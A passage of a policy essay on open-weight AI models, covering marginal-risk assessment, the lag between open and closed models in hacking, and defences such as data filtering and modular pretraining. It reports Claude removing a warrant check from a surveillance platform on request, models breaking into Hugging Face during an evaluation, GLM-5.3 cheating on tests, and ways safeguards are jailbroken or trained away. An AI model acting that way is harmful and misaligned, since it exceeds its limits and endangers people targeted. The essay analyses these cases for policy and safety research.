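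All of this is the account of Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits from showing how much misuse it can catch. But the report also records failures. Part of the biology platform's traffic went through a service that kept no record of what users sent. In a separate case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller, innocent-looking tasks.

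In Mali, a consultant used Claude, a closed model, to write software for the state intelligence service, including a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant check from the part that compiles files on individuals. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform runs on local models on the intelligence service's own machines, so the ban did not affect it. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone had removed safeguards from those models, or whether the models would have refused the work in the first place.

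## How much harm removable safeguards add

Some of the harm people do with modified models would have happened without them. A blackmailer who makes a fake nude picture with an open-weight model might otherwise have used Photoshop, and a fraudster who uses a modified model to write a scam email might have tricked a closed one into writing it. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible.

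In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for assessing how much risk open models add. They point out that an open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens and still add little risk if the same information is on the public web. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities and non-profits, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which had a stake in open models.

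### Six steps for assessing a threat

The method takes one kind of misuse at a time. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then the risk that exists without open models and the defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. Finally, the analyst considers how easily new defences could deal with any added risk and states the assumptions behind the conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples.

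| Step | Finding software vulnerabilities automatically | Making fake nude images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | People target acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated search tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
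| Existing defences | Companies layer their security and reward people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | The authors knew of no successful criminal use | Non-experts can use open models adapted to depict a specific person, and there are known victims |
| New defences | Defenders can use the same models | Stopping the spread of the models is not feasible, but hosts can remove versions made for this purpose |
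| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Added risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Developers lose control of the weights in both cases, but the results differ. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Their conclusions about the danger could still be right, but those six studies on their own didn't show that open models had increased it.

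The finding on fake images has held up, as the 2026 tests of image-editing tools on Hugging Face showed. The finding on hacking is out of date because open models have since become much better at hacking. It relied on a lack of known cases and the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, adopted the marginal-risk approach in a 2024 report on open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models already released. Most organisations that commented on the plan supported this approach. They included Meta and Microsoft, which had commercial reasons to like it, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

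In July 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency acknowledging that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the edition before the one by Bengio and colleagues cited earlier, also uses marginal risk to keep restrictions in proportion to the danger.

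### A formula for added harm

The comparison comes down to a short formula:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the modified model − success rate with the best alternative) × harm per success

The best alternative is whatever would serve the person best if the modified model did not exist. It could be a jailbroken closed model, an older open model, a search engine or a human accomplice.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain fraud. If 1.2% succeed with the modified model and 1.0% would have succeeded with the best alternative, the model raises the number of successful frauds from 10 to 12. If each fraud costs its victim $50,000, the added harm is $100,000.

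Now suppose that the best alternative was a closed model whose provider improves the safeguards until only 0.2% of attempts with it succeed. The modified model still produces 12 successes, but without it there would be only two. It now adds ten successes and $500,000 of harm, although it is the same model as before.

How much harm an open model adds depends partly on how well other companies guard their closed models. Withholding an open model achieves little if closed ones are easy to jailbreak. But if closed models are well guarded, an open model gives people a way around those safeguards, which removes most of their benefit to society. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and recommend checking how good its defences are.

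In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, the successor to the open model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. That would put hacking closer to the second invented case, in which the closed alternative is well guarded. But Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude, and a determined attacker who failed with simple techniques would also try more sophisticated ones. Three months earlier, Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

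The formula also assumes that people make the same number of attempts either way. They may make more with a model that costs little and has no provider watching. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open model. At advertised prices, hacking tasks that both models solved reliably cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with the open model. If the modified model in the second invented case led to 1,500 attempts instead of 1,000, it would produce 18 successes and add 16.

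An average also hides differences between people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. A modified model may add little to what a professional team with good alternatives can do, but more to what a beginner can do, who may have no alternatives and can download a version that someone else has altered.

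Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to commit most of the misuse of the largest open models, because running and retraining those models takes a lot of computing power. That protection may not last long, because models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the leading models within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

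Kapoor and colleagues say their method can't by itself settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the added benefits or account for what people lose if the developer withholds the model.

### The safety gap

Researchers assess marginal risk by comparing a model with its alternatives. To measure what safeguards contribute, they have to compare the same model with and without them. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (FAR.AI, 2025) calls the difference in dangerous capability between the two versions the safety gap. In FAR.AI's tests of one family of models on chemistry questions, the gap widened as the models got larger.

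If this pattern holds more widely, tests of a model with its refusals intact will reveal less about the danger as models grow. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the gap before training, while they can still change the model's size and the effort they put into safeguards.

A wide safety gap doesn't always mean a large marginal risk. If people can already download an equally capable model that never refuses, removing another model's refusals adds almost no risk. A model with a narrow safety gap can also pose a large marginal risk, and GLM-5.3 comes close to being an example. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular gave the published version 13 simulated attacks to carry out. The model refused none of them and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight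 model.

Refusals were rare for this kind of task, so removing safeguards could add very little harm. UK AISI reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two earlier Chinese models. The ability to remove safeguards matters most for open models that, like gpt-oss, refuse reliably until someone alters them. For models with weak safeguards, the more important decision is whether to publish the weights at all.

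### How long defenders have to prepare

Closed models usually reach a new level of ability before open ones. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this lag to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a similar model. In its 2024 report, NTIA advised the government to track the lag, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

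In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines results from many tests of general ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when Epoch estimated it at about three months.

UK AISI measured hacking ability separately and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulations also lack the active defenders that a well-protected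 company would have.

| Estimate | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure, for GLM-5.3, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. UK AISI's two figures suggest that the gap in hacking narrowed. Epoch used different tests from UK AISI, so Barry's figure doesn't show that the gap widened again.

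All these estimates are rough. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it adds that people often run open models through outside services, which may make the models perform worse and the gap look larger. Interconnects criticises the use of simple, standard test setups, since developers train their models to work with particular software. In a separate test, Irregular checked whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in public code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Irregular had seen closed models do this too.

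Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how much defenders can do in a few months. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as an open model with comparable abilities. Barry's estimate is less alarming, because a lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from the start of the year, before Mythos Preview. Defenders may therefore have somewhat longer before an open model fully matches Mythos Preview.

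Z.ai also gave some defenders extra time. According to Tse and colleagues, it let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first and published the weights last. (Z.ai employees helped write that account.)

For some attacks, the lag between models hardly matters. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Users are exposed to such attacks from the time a fix is published until it is installed, so faster updates would help defenders more than a longer wait for the next open model.

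The lag also limits how much harm one developer can prevent by holding back a model. Suppose there are 250 attempts a month, and a competitor will publish an equivalent model in four months. Holding the model back then prevents only the successes it would have added to those 1,000 attempts, which is two in the first invented case above and ten in the second. Holding it back prevents more if defenders use the four months to make later attacks harder.

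### When small steps add up

Each published model becomes one of the alternatives against which the next is compared. Under NTIA's third condition, assessments count only the risk a new model adds beyond that of open models already released.

Suppose that 1.0% of attempts at some crime succeed before any open model is available, and that each new release raises the rate by 0.2 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds only two successes per 1,000 attempts. But after ten releases the rate is 3.0%, or 30 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of ten, although nobody ever decided that 20 more victims would be acceptable.

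The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it is too late to jump out. It proposes deciding first how much total risk is tolerable, then judging every release against that fixed limit. In the invented example, the third release would fail a limit of 1.5%, even though it adds no more risk than the first. But someone has to choose the limit, and total risk is often harder to measure than the difference in risk between two models.

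Tse and colleagues accept the objection and recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend. They also want stricter limits on dangerous capability for open models than for closed ones, even though an open-weight developer helped write their framework. Yet part of their scheme has the same weakness. They recommend lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones, and a model can come to qualify merely because closed models have improved. Their fixed "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend a release, guard against this only if they are set at the right level.

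Another reply is that the total doesn't have to rise, because society can improve its defences. If better security halved every success rate in the example, the rate after ten releases would be 1.5%, and each release would add one success per 1,000 attempts instead of two. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which makes an attack harder whichever model the attacker uses. This reply works only while defences improve as fast as models do, and the developer who publishes the model usually doesn't pay for those defences.

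A defender of marginal risk could also say that the objection treats a decision about one release as a decision about all ten. A developer considering the tenth release can't undo the other nine, so holding back would prevent two successes per 1,000 attempts, not 20. This is correct for one developer, but a government making a rule for all ten releases should compare the world with them to the world without them. NTIA saw part of this problem when it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

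### Catastrophes that leave no record

The formula requires a success rate, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it for the worst harms. There is no known case of someone causing a pandemic with the help of a modified model, but that is only somewhat reassuring.

Suppose investigators knew that 1,000 people had tried to cause a pandemic and all had failed. By a standard statistical rule, the true success rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%. At the top of that range, another 1,000 attempts would lead to about three pandemics. In reality, investigators don't know how many people have tried.

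NTIA recognised that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a model's release, when it is too late to withdraw the weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

Researchers can still test some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial to test whether beginners could do some of the practical work, and OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. The results show what a model makes possible, but not how many people would attempt an attack or how many the police would stop.

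Supporters of open release can fairly object that a missing record can't justify every restriction, or developers could never publish anything new. Disasters that open models help prevent leave no record either. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) suggest making caution depend on capability. They accept the loss of control over weaker models, because even a modified copy can do only limited damage, but they oppose publishing the weights of the most capable ones. On this view, the lack of a record is a reason for caution with a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but a poor reason to withhold a small model that could at worst write a more convincing scam email, since fraud is common enough for researchers to study how much such a model adds to it.

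## Whether a model can be open and keep its safeguards

If a developer could publish a model that anyone could study and adapt but nobody could easily turn to certain harmful uses, removable safeguards would be an avoidable defect. A developer who ignored the safer design would have to explain why, much as a manufacturer would under American product liability law. If no such design is possible, removability is an unavoidable drawback of openness, and people have to weigh it against the benefits of open models. Researchers have made some progress towards such a design for dangerous biology, but much less for hacking.

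### Suppressing what a model has learned

In "machine unlearning", a developer trains a model further to do badly on one subject while keeping its other abilities. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning obscures hazardous knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods. *Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, puts the figure at fewer than 100 examples, and a hobbyist could fine-tune a model on either number.

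*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that safety training often adds a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. This is a likely reason that safeguards can be removed. Such training is like deleting a book's entry from a library catalogue but leaving the book on the shelf.

Other researchers try to make the safeguards harder to remove. In one kind of tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to retrain the model, then adjusts the weights to make the attempt less effective. Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material.

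People who design these defences often report that the defences withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. A step is one adjustment of the weights and usually uses several examples, so the two figures are closer than they look. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more laborious.

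### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. Researchers from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data without biology texts that might help someone make a weapon.

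Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words typical of the unwanted research. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these words to be flagged. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, can then judge the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main training set they skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document.

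The researchers tested the models on background knowledge related to biological weapons, which is harmless in itself. They started with a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions, but a model could get 46% right just by picking the longest answer. So they excluded questions that other models could guess, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

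The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or word fragments) of scientific text about the missing subject, but the models still resisted relearning it. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly disabled circuit breaking, didn't restore the knowledge either. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore less likely to bring back a dangerous ability by accident.

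Ten thousand steps is limited protection, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the biology texts and test questions they used belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to produce. But nobody knows how much data a real attacker would need.

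*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer method that removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, training without the filter could match the filtered model's performance on the unwanted subject with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This effect grew with model size, so larger models may benefit more from filtering.

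Evidence from gpt-oss, a widely used model, is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the model's training data, but Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own research as finding the filter ineffective. They suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal, and note that developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to filter it.

Wallace and colleagues report that even after OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025. It also stayed below the level of biological and hacking ability that OpenAI classes as "High". This result doesn't show that a more capable model with the same filter would be safe.

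### Hidden and absent abilities

O'Brien and colleagues' models had no refusal training, so their low scores reflect missing knowledge rather than refusals. Refusal training hides an ability the model still has, whereas successful filtering prevents the model from acquiring it. If a developer trained a filtered model to refuse and someone removed the refusals, the model would comply with more requests but would still lack most of the filtered knowledge.

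| What someone does with the weights | Model that only learned to refuse | Model trained on well-filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the refusals | It uses the knowledge it already had | It complies, but lacks the knowledge |
| Fine-tunes it on harmless text | It may begin to comply | The knowledge did not return in tests |
| Fine-tunes it on the dangerous subject | It complies and may learn more | It learns slowly, and needs suitable data |
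| Gives it a document with the answer | It can use the document once it stops refusing | It can use the document |

Filtering doesn't work equally well for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which developers filtered out toxic or generally harmful text. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. They tentatively suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts from a few documents to help with a virus, but can insult someone without knowing any rare facts.

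If they are right, filtering can do little about much of the documented misuse, because scam emails, threats and abusive sexual stories require mostly ordinary language. Filtering has worked best in biology, where an attack could kill the most people but there is little evidence that models have helped anyone carry one out.

### Modules that a developer can take out

A filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge even when vaccine researchers need it. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but training is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get several versions of a model from one training run.

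Researchers have added a small module for each sensitive subject to the layers of an ordinary model. Training on a virology paper always adjusts the virology module but only sometimes adjusts the shared core. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in that module, and deleting it removes most of what the model learned about the subject. One training run with four modules gives 16 possible versions of the model, since each module can be kept or deleted. In the main comparison, training five separate filtered models took five times as much computation as training the single modular one.

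Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for confidential code. They scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary one:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to match this model's performance ÷ training it needs to reach its own final performance

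A score of 1 means that the two models do equally well on the subject, and a low score means that the modular model has learned little about it. When half the training data had no subject labels, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Handling missing labels well matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But a model that scores 0.60 predicts text about virology as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, so it still knows a good deal about the subject. Scores on removed subjects fell as models grew.

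Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning. The modular models resisted about as well as filtered models and much better than a model that had gone through unlearning. However, they used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

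Most of the team works at AE Studio, a technology company. Two of the 11 authors work at Anthropic, which also provided computing power for the larger experiments. Dario Amodei mentioned the research in his July statement for Anthropic as a possibly promising way to make open models safer, and said that testing should settle whether such methods work.

A developer could delete the risky modules and publish everything else. It could also keep the complete model for paying or vetted customers, so a company like Anthropic has a commercial reason to favor the design. The design would only partly satisfy people who want open weights because they fear that a few companies will control the best models.

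### When harmful and useful knowledge overlap

Removing a subject from a model's training data works only if users don't need the model to know about it. Repairing a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it, and Clare and colleagues note that strong coding skills are commercially valuable but can also help attackers. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate defensive from offensive hacking.

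The modular experiments included cybersecurity, but they don't answer that question. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while the shared core was still trained on a large collection of ordinary code. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text and did not test whether they could carry out attacks. A model without the module might have less knowledge of the academic literature but still be able to find a bug.

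A filter that removed hacking ability would also hurt defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model to analyze thousands of attack commands, and a model trained without such commands would probably have been much less useful.

Biology has a milder version of the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues checked that their filtered models still understood harmless biology at school and college level, but they left out virology and medical genetics because the questions overlapped too much with the dangerous material. Their results therefore don't show how much a virologist would lose. The word list also caught many harmless documents, although a more accurate filter could reduce that loss.

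### Supplying the missing knowledge later

A model can use facts supplied in its prompt even if it didn't learn them in training. O'Brien and colleagues, with help from an AI model, wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then gave their models each question along with the relevant summary. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the summaries this way, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the summaries.

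O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the information by searching, a person probably could too, so the model would add little. This is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, in which someone has to know what to look for and which of two conflicting papers to trust. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine might still help less than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

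Sharing restored models weakens the protection further. Suppose it costs $50,000 to assemble the data and train the missing knowledge back into a model. That would put off most individuals. But if one group pays and publishes the result, and 10,000 people download it, the cost averages $5 a person. Filtering then protects the public only while nobody with the money and skill shares a restored model, or while hosts keep taking such models down.

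In the Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned that a model trained without dangerous material might be "naive" and fail to notice that someone was using it maliciously. For example, it might help with one innocent-looking step of a plan because it had never learned what the step was for.

This hardly matters for a modified model, which would comply even if it recognised the plan. It matters more for unmodified copies and for companies that offer a filtered model as a service, though these companies could add a separate classifier trained to recognise the danger. The filtered model might also be unable to help much with the rest of the plan, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

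### What tamper resistance would cost legitimate users

A defence that stops criminals from altering a model may also stop people with good reasons to alter it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent a published model from learning a chosen ability, even from clean data it has never seen, while keeping its normal usefulness. If that worked for virology, a vaccine laboratory might fine-tune the model on its own research and get little improvement, because the defence applies regardless of who does the fine-tuning.

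Refusals that resist removal would also hinder research on why models refuse and tests of what they can do when they don't. Filtering training data interferes less with this work because it leaves refusals as easy to alter as before. Researchers can experiment with refusals, and users can remove a political block, without restoring the model's missing knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues also published their filtered and unfiltered models, so others can study how a gap in knowledge appears in a model's internals.

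Filtering can also be abused. Perplexity removed the political refusals in DeepSeek's R1 by retraining it, but a government could require developers to leave censored topics out of the training data, and every later version of the model would have the same gaps. Users could still give the model documents about the missing history, but only if they knew something was missing.

Some obstacles for researchers are legal. Casper and colleagues report that certain major developers of open models don't consistently promise not to act against good-faith safety testers, and that some use legal terms or technical barriers against such testing. A developer that made its model harder to alter could reduce the burden on researchers by giving them permission and an unprotected copy, but independent researchers would then depend on its approval, as they do with closed models.

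### How far developers have got

Clare and colleagues called the techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models "immature" in November 2025. Casper and colleagues' review, published in a journal in March 2026, lists 16 unsolved technical problems and treats data filtering as the most promising defence against tampering. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering, so the review isn't an independent endorsement. Researchers have not yet shown that filtering protects a leading model against a determined attacker. But it costs little and has worked in small models, so a critic can reasonably ask why a developer of a capable open model did not try it for biology. The critic can't point to a comparable method for hacking.

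Few developers say much about how they make safeguards hard to remove. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, one from each developer. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after someone had altered it. The others may have done such work without publishing it.

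Developers could also stop short of full openness. They could let users run most of a model on their own machines and keep some layers on a server. This slows the model down, because the two parts have to exchange data for every word fragment. Attackers can also easily reconstruct a small hidden portion of a small model, and it is unclear how much harder this is with a large one. Developers could instead publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs they have encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and the larger gpt-oss model is more than a thousand times bigger. Casper and colleagues see these arrangements mainly as stages on the way to a full release, since users can't run the whole model independently.

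Private companies have little incentive to solve the remaining problems. Research on tamper resistance is expensive, and even a successful defence only delays an attacker. Most of the people a defence protects have no connection to the developer, while customers notice at once if it makes the model perform worse.

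## Tests for telling legitimate research from concrete risk

Developers can keep some dangerous biology out of a model, but they have no comparable method for hacking, so separating research from danger requires looking at how people use the weights. Companies, governments and researchers already rely on five tests, each of which fails in some cases: a person's stated purpose, who they are, what the modified model can do, what they do with it, and what precautions they take.

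### The stated purpose

The easiest test is to ask people what they want the model for. Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, removes the refusals from open-weight models and sells access to the results. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes a co-founder who gives a defensive purpose, saying he wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. Security teams do work this way, since they have to imitate an attack to find out whether a bank's systems would withstand one.

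But an attacker can easily claim the same purpose, and attackers in recent break-ins told models that their work was defensive. Purposes also change, and a student who alters a model for a thesis still has the file after graduating.

Even a sincere purpose doesn't prevent harm. OpenAI was running a genuine safety evaluation in July 2026 when its models broke into Hugging Face.

Toh and Jain give purpose a smaller role. They sort AI systems into three tiers, from teaching models that people may use anonymously to the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use. If a developer offers a system for defence or aviation, it goes in the strictest tier. But calling a powerful system educational doesn't move it to a looser tier, because a stated purpose can only add restrictions, so nobody would gain by inventing a harmless one. The drawback is that a defender who needs a powerful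 model gains nothing by stating their purpose honestly, and must instead have the gatekeeper's trust.

### The person

Some AI companies relax restrictions for people they have vetted, as OpenAI does through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected developers a Mythos-class model so they can fix vulnerabilities before similar models are released, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. People who have given their names risk consequences if they misuse the model, and the company can revoke their access.

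Sometimes a test for legitimate research has to consider who is doing the work as well as why. Making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in the UK, so a charity that tested whether an AI model would produce them risked breaking the law. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise chosen testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations. Because testers would be named in advance, anyone else caught with such images couldn't use testing as an excuse, as they could if a good purpose were enough.

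However, vetting can be too slow in an emergency. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the break-in. Vetting also favours established organisations over unknown students, and a vetted person can still misuse or leak what they receive.

Some tests work only if the company doesn't know who is conducting them. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT for help planning attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four services put up some resistance, including refusals and account suspensions, but that the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. If the companies had recognised the investigators and given them special access, the results wouldn't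 have shown what a stranger could obtain.

With an open-weight model, there may be nobody to vet users. A developer can ask people to register before they download the weights, but the check stops working as soon as one of them uploads a copy elsewhere.

### What the modified model can do

A capability test doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, separates what a model could contribute to an attack from what it will share. Safeguards determine how much of the model's capability a user can get, so once someone removes them, capability is the only limit that matters.

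This reasoning supports keeping the most dangerous models private regardless of who asks for them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, argue that governments should keep AI that could help make weapons away from terrorists and other "rogue actors", much as they restrict nuclear material. They write that access to unsecured or open-weight AI increases the danger, and they want strong protection for the weights of the most advanced systems. Publishing a model that could substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction would defeat that policy, however good the developer's reasons.

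OpenAI applied a capability test to gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked whether that version reached the level it calls "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not. OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would give the public much more biological ability than existing open models already did. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it.

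These questions can give different answers. A model could fall below "High" and still be much more dangerous than any public model, or exceed "High" when several published models already do. A developer that asks only about the fixed level could miss a large increase in risk, and one that asks only about the increase could contribute to a long series of small increases. OpenAI was right to ask both questions, though it set the level itself.

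Capability tests can separate recent models quite sharply. In Anthropic's tests, as Tom's Hardware describes them, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos did so in 56. On a harder kind of attack, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had a success rate of 0%. Anthropic competes with the developers of all three open models, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also reported that GLM-5.3 could automate attacks at a level similar to Mythos.

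It is much less clear where to set the limit. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the case for restricting open models becomes much stronger once they consistently outperform human experts at hacking. But a model could do a great deal of damage before then by letting beginners work at the level of a mediocre professional.

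Models that do other kinds of harm can pass a test designed for catastrophes. An image editor that makes fake nude pictures can't help with a pathogen, but each picture can hurt someone. A capability result also describes a model only at the time of testing. People may later get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025 by connecting it to better software or training it on data that OpenAI didn't have.

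### The act

Altering a model in private, publishing it and selling access to it expose very different numbers of people to risk. OpenAI trained dangerous versions of gpt-oss, kept them private and published only the ordinary one. Under the act test, that training was defensible, but publishing the dangerous versions would not have been.

Selling access falls between private use and publication. A seller that keeps the weights can block a customer, add a filter or close the service, but it can reach people who could never have run the model themselves. Tom's Hardware notes that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. Most individuals who download it lack that power, so they can't make practical use of the model until someone offers it through a web browser. *Guardrails Under Test* therefore argues that safety obligations should cover companies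 that run models for others, as well as developers.

Small models don't have this barrier. WXXI News reports that Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that people can now modify and run a model on a laptop costing "like 400 bucks". Publishing a small model is therefore enough to reach many people.

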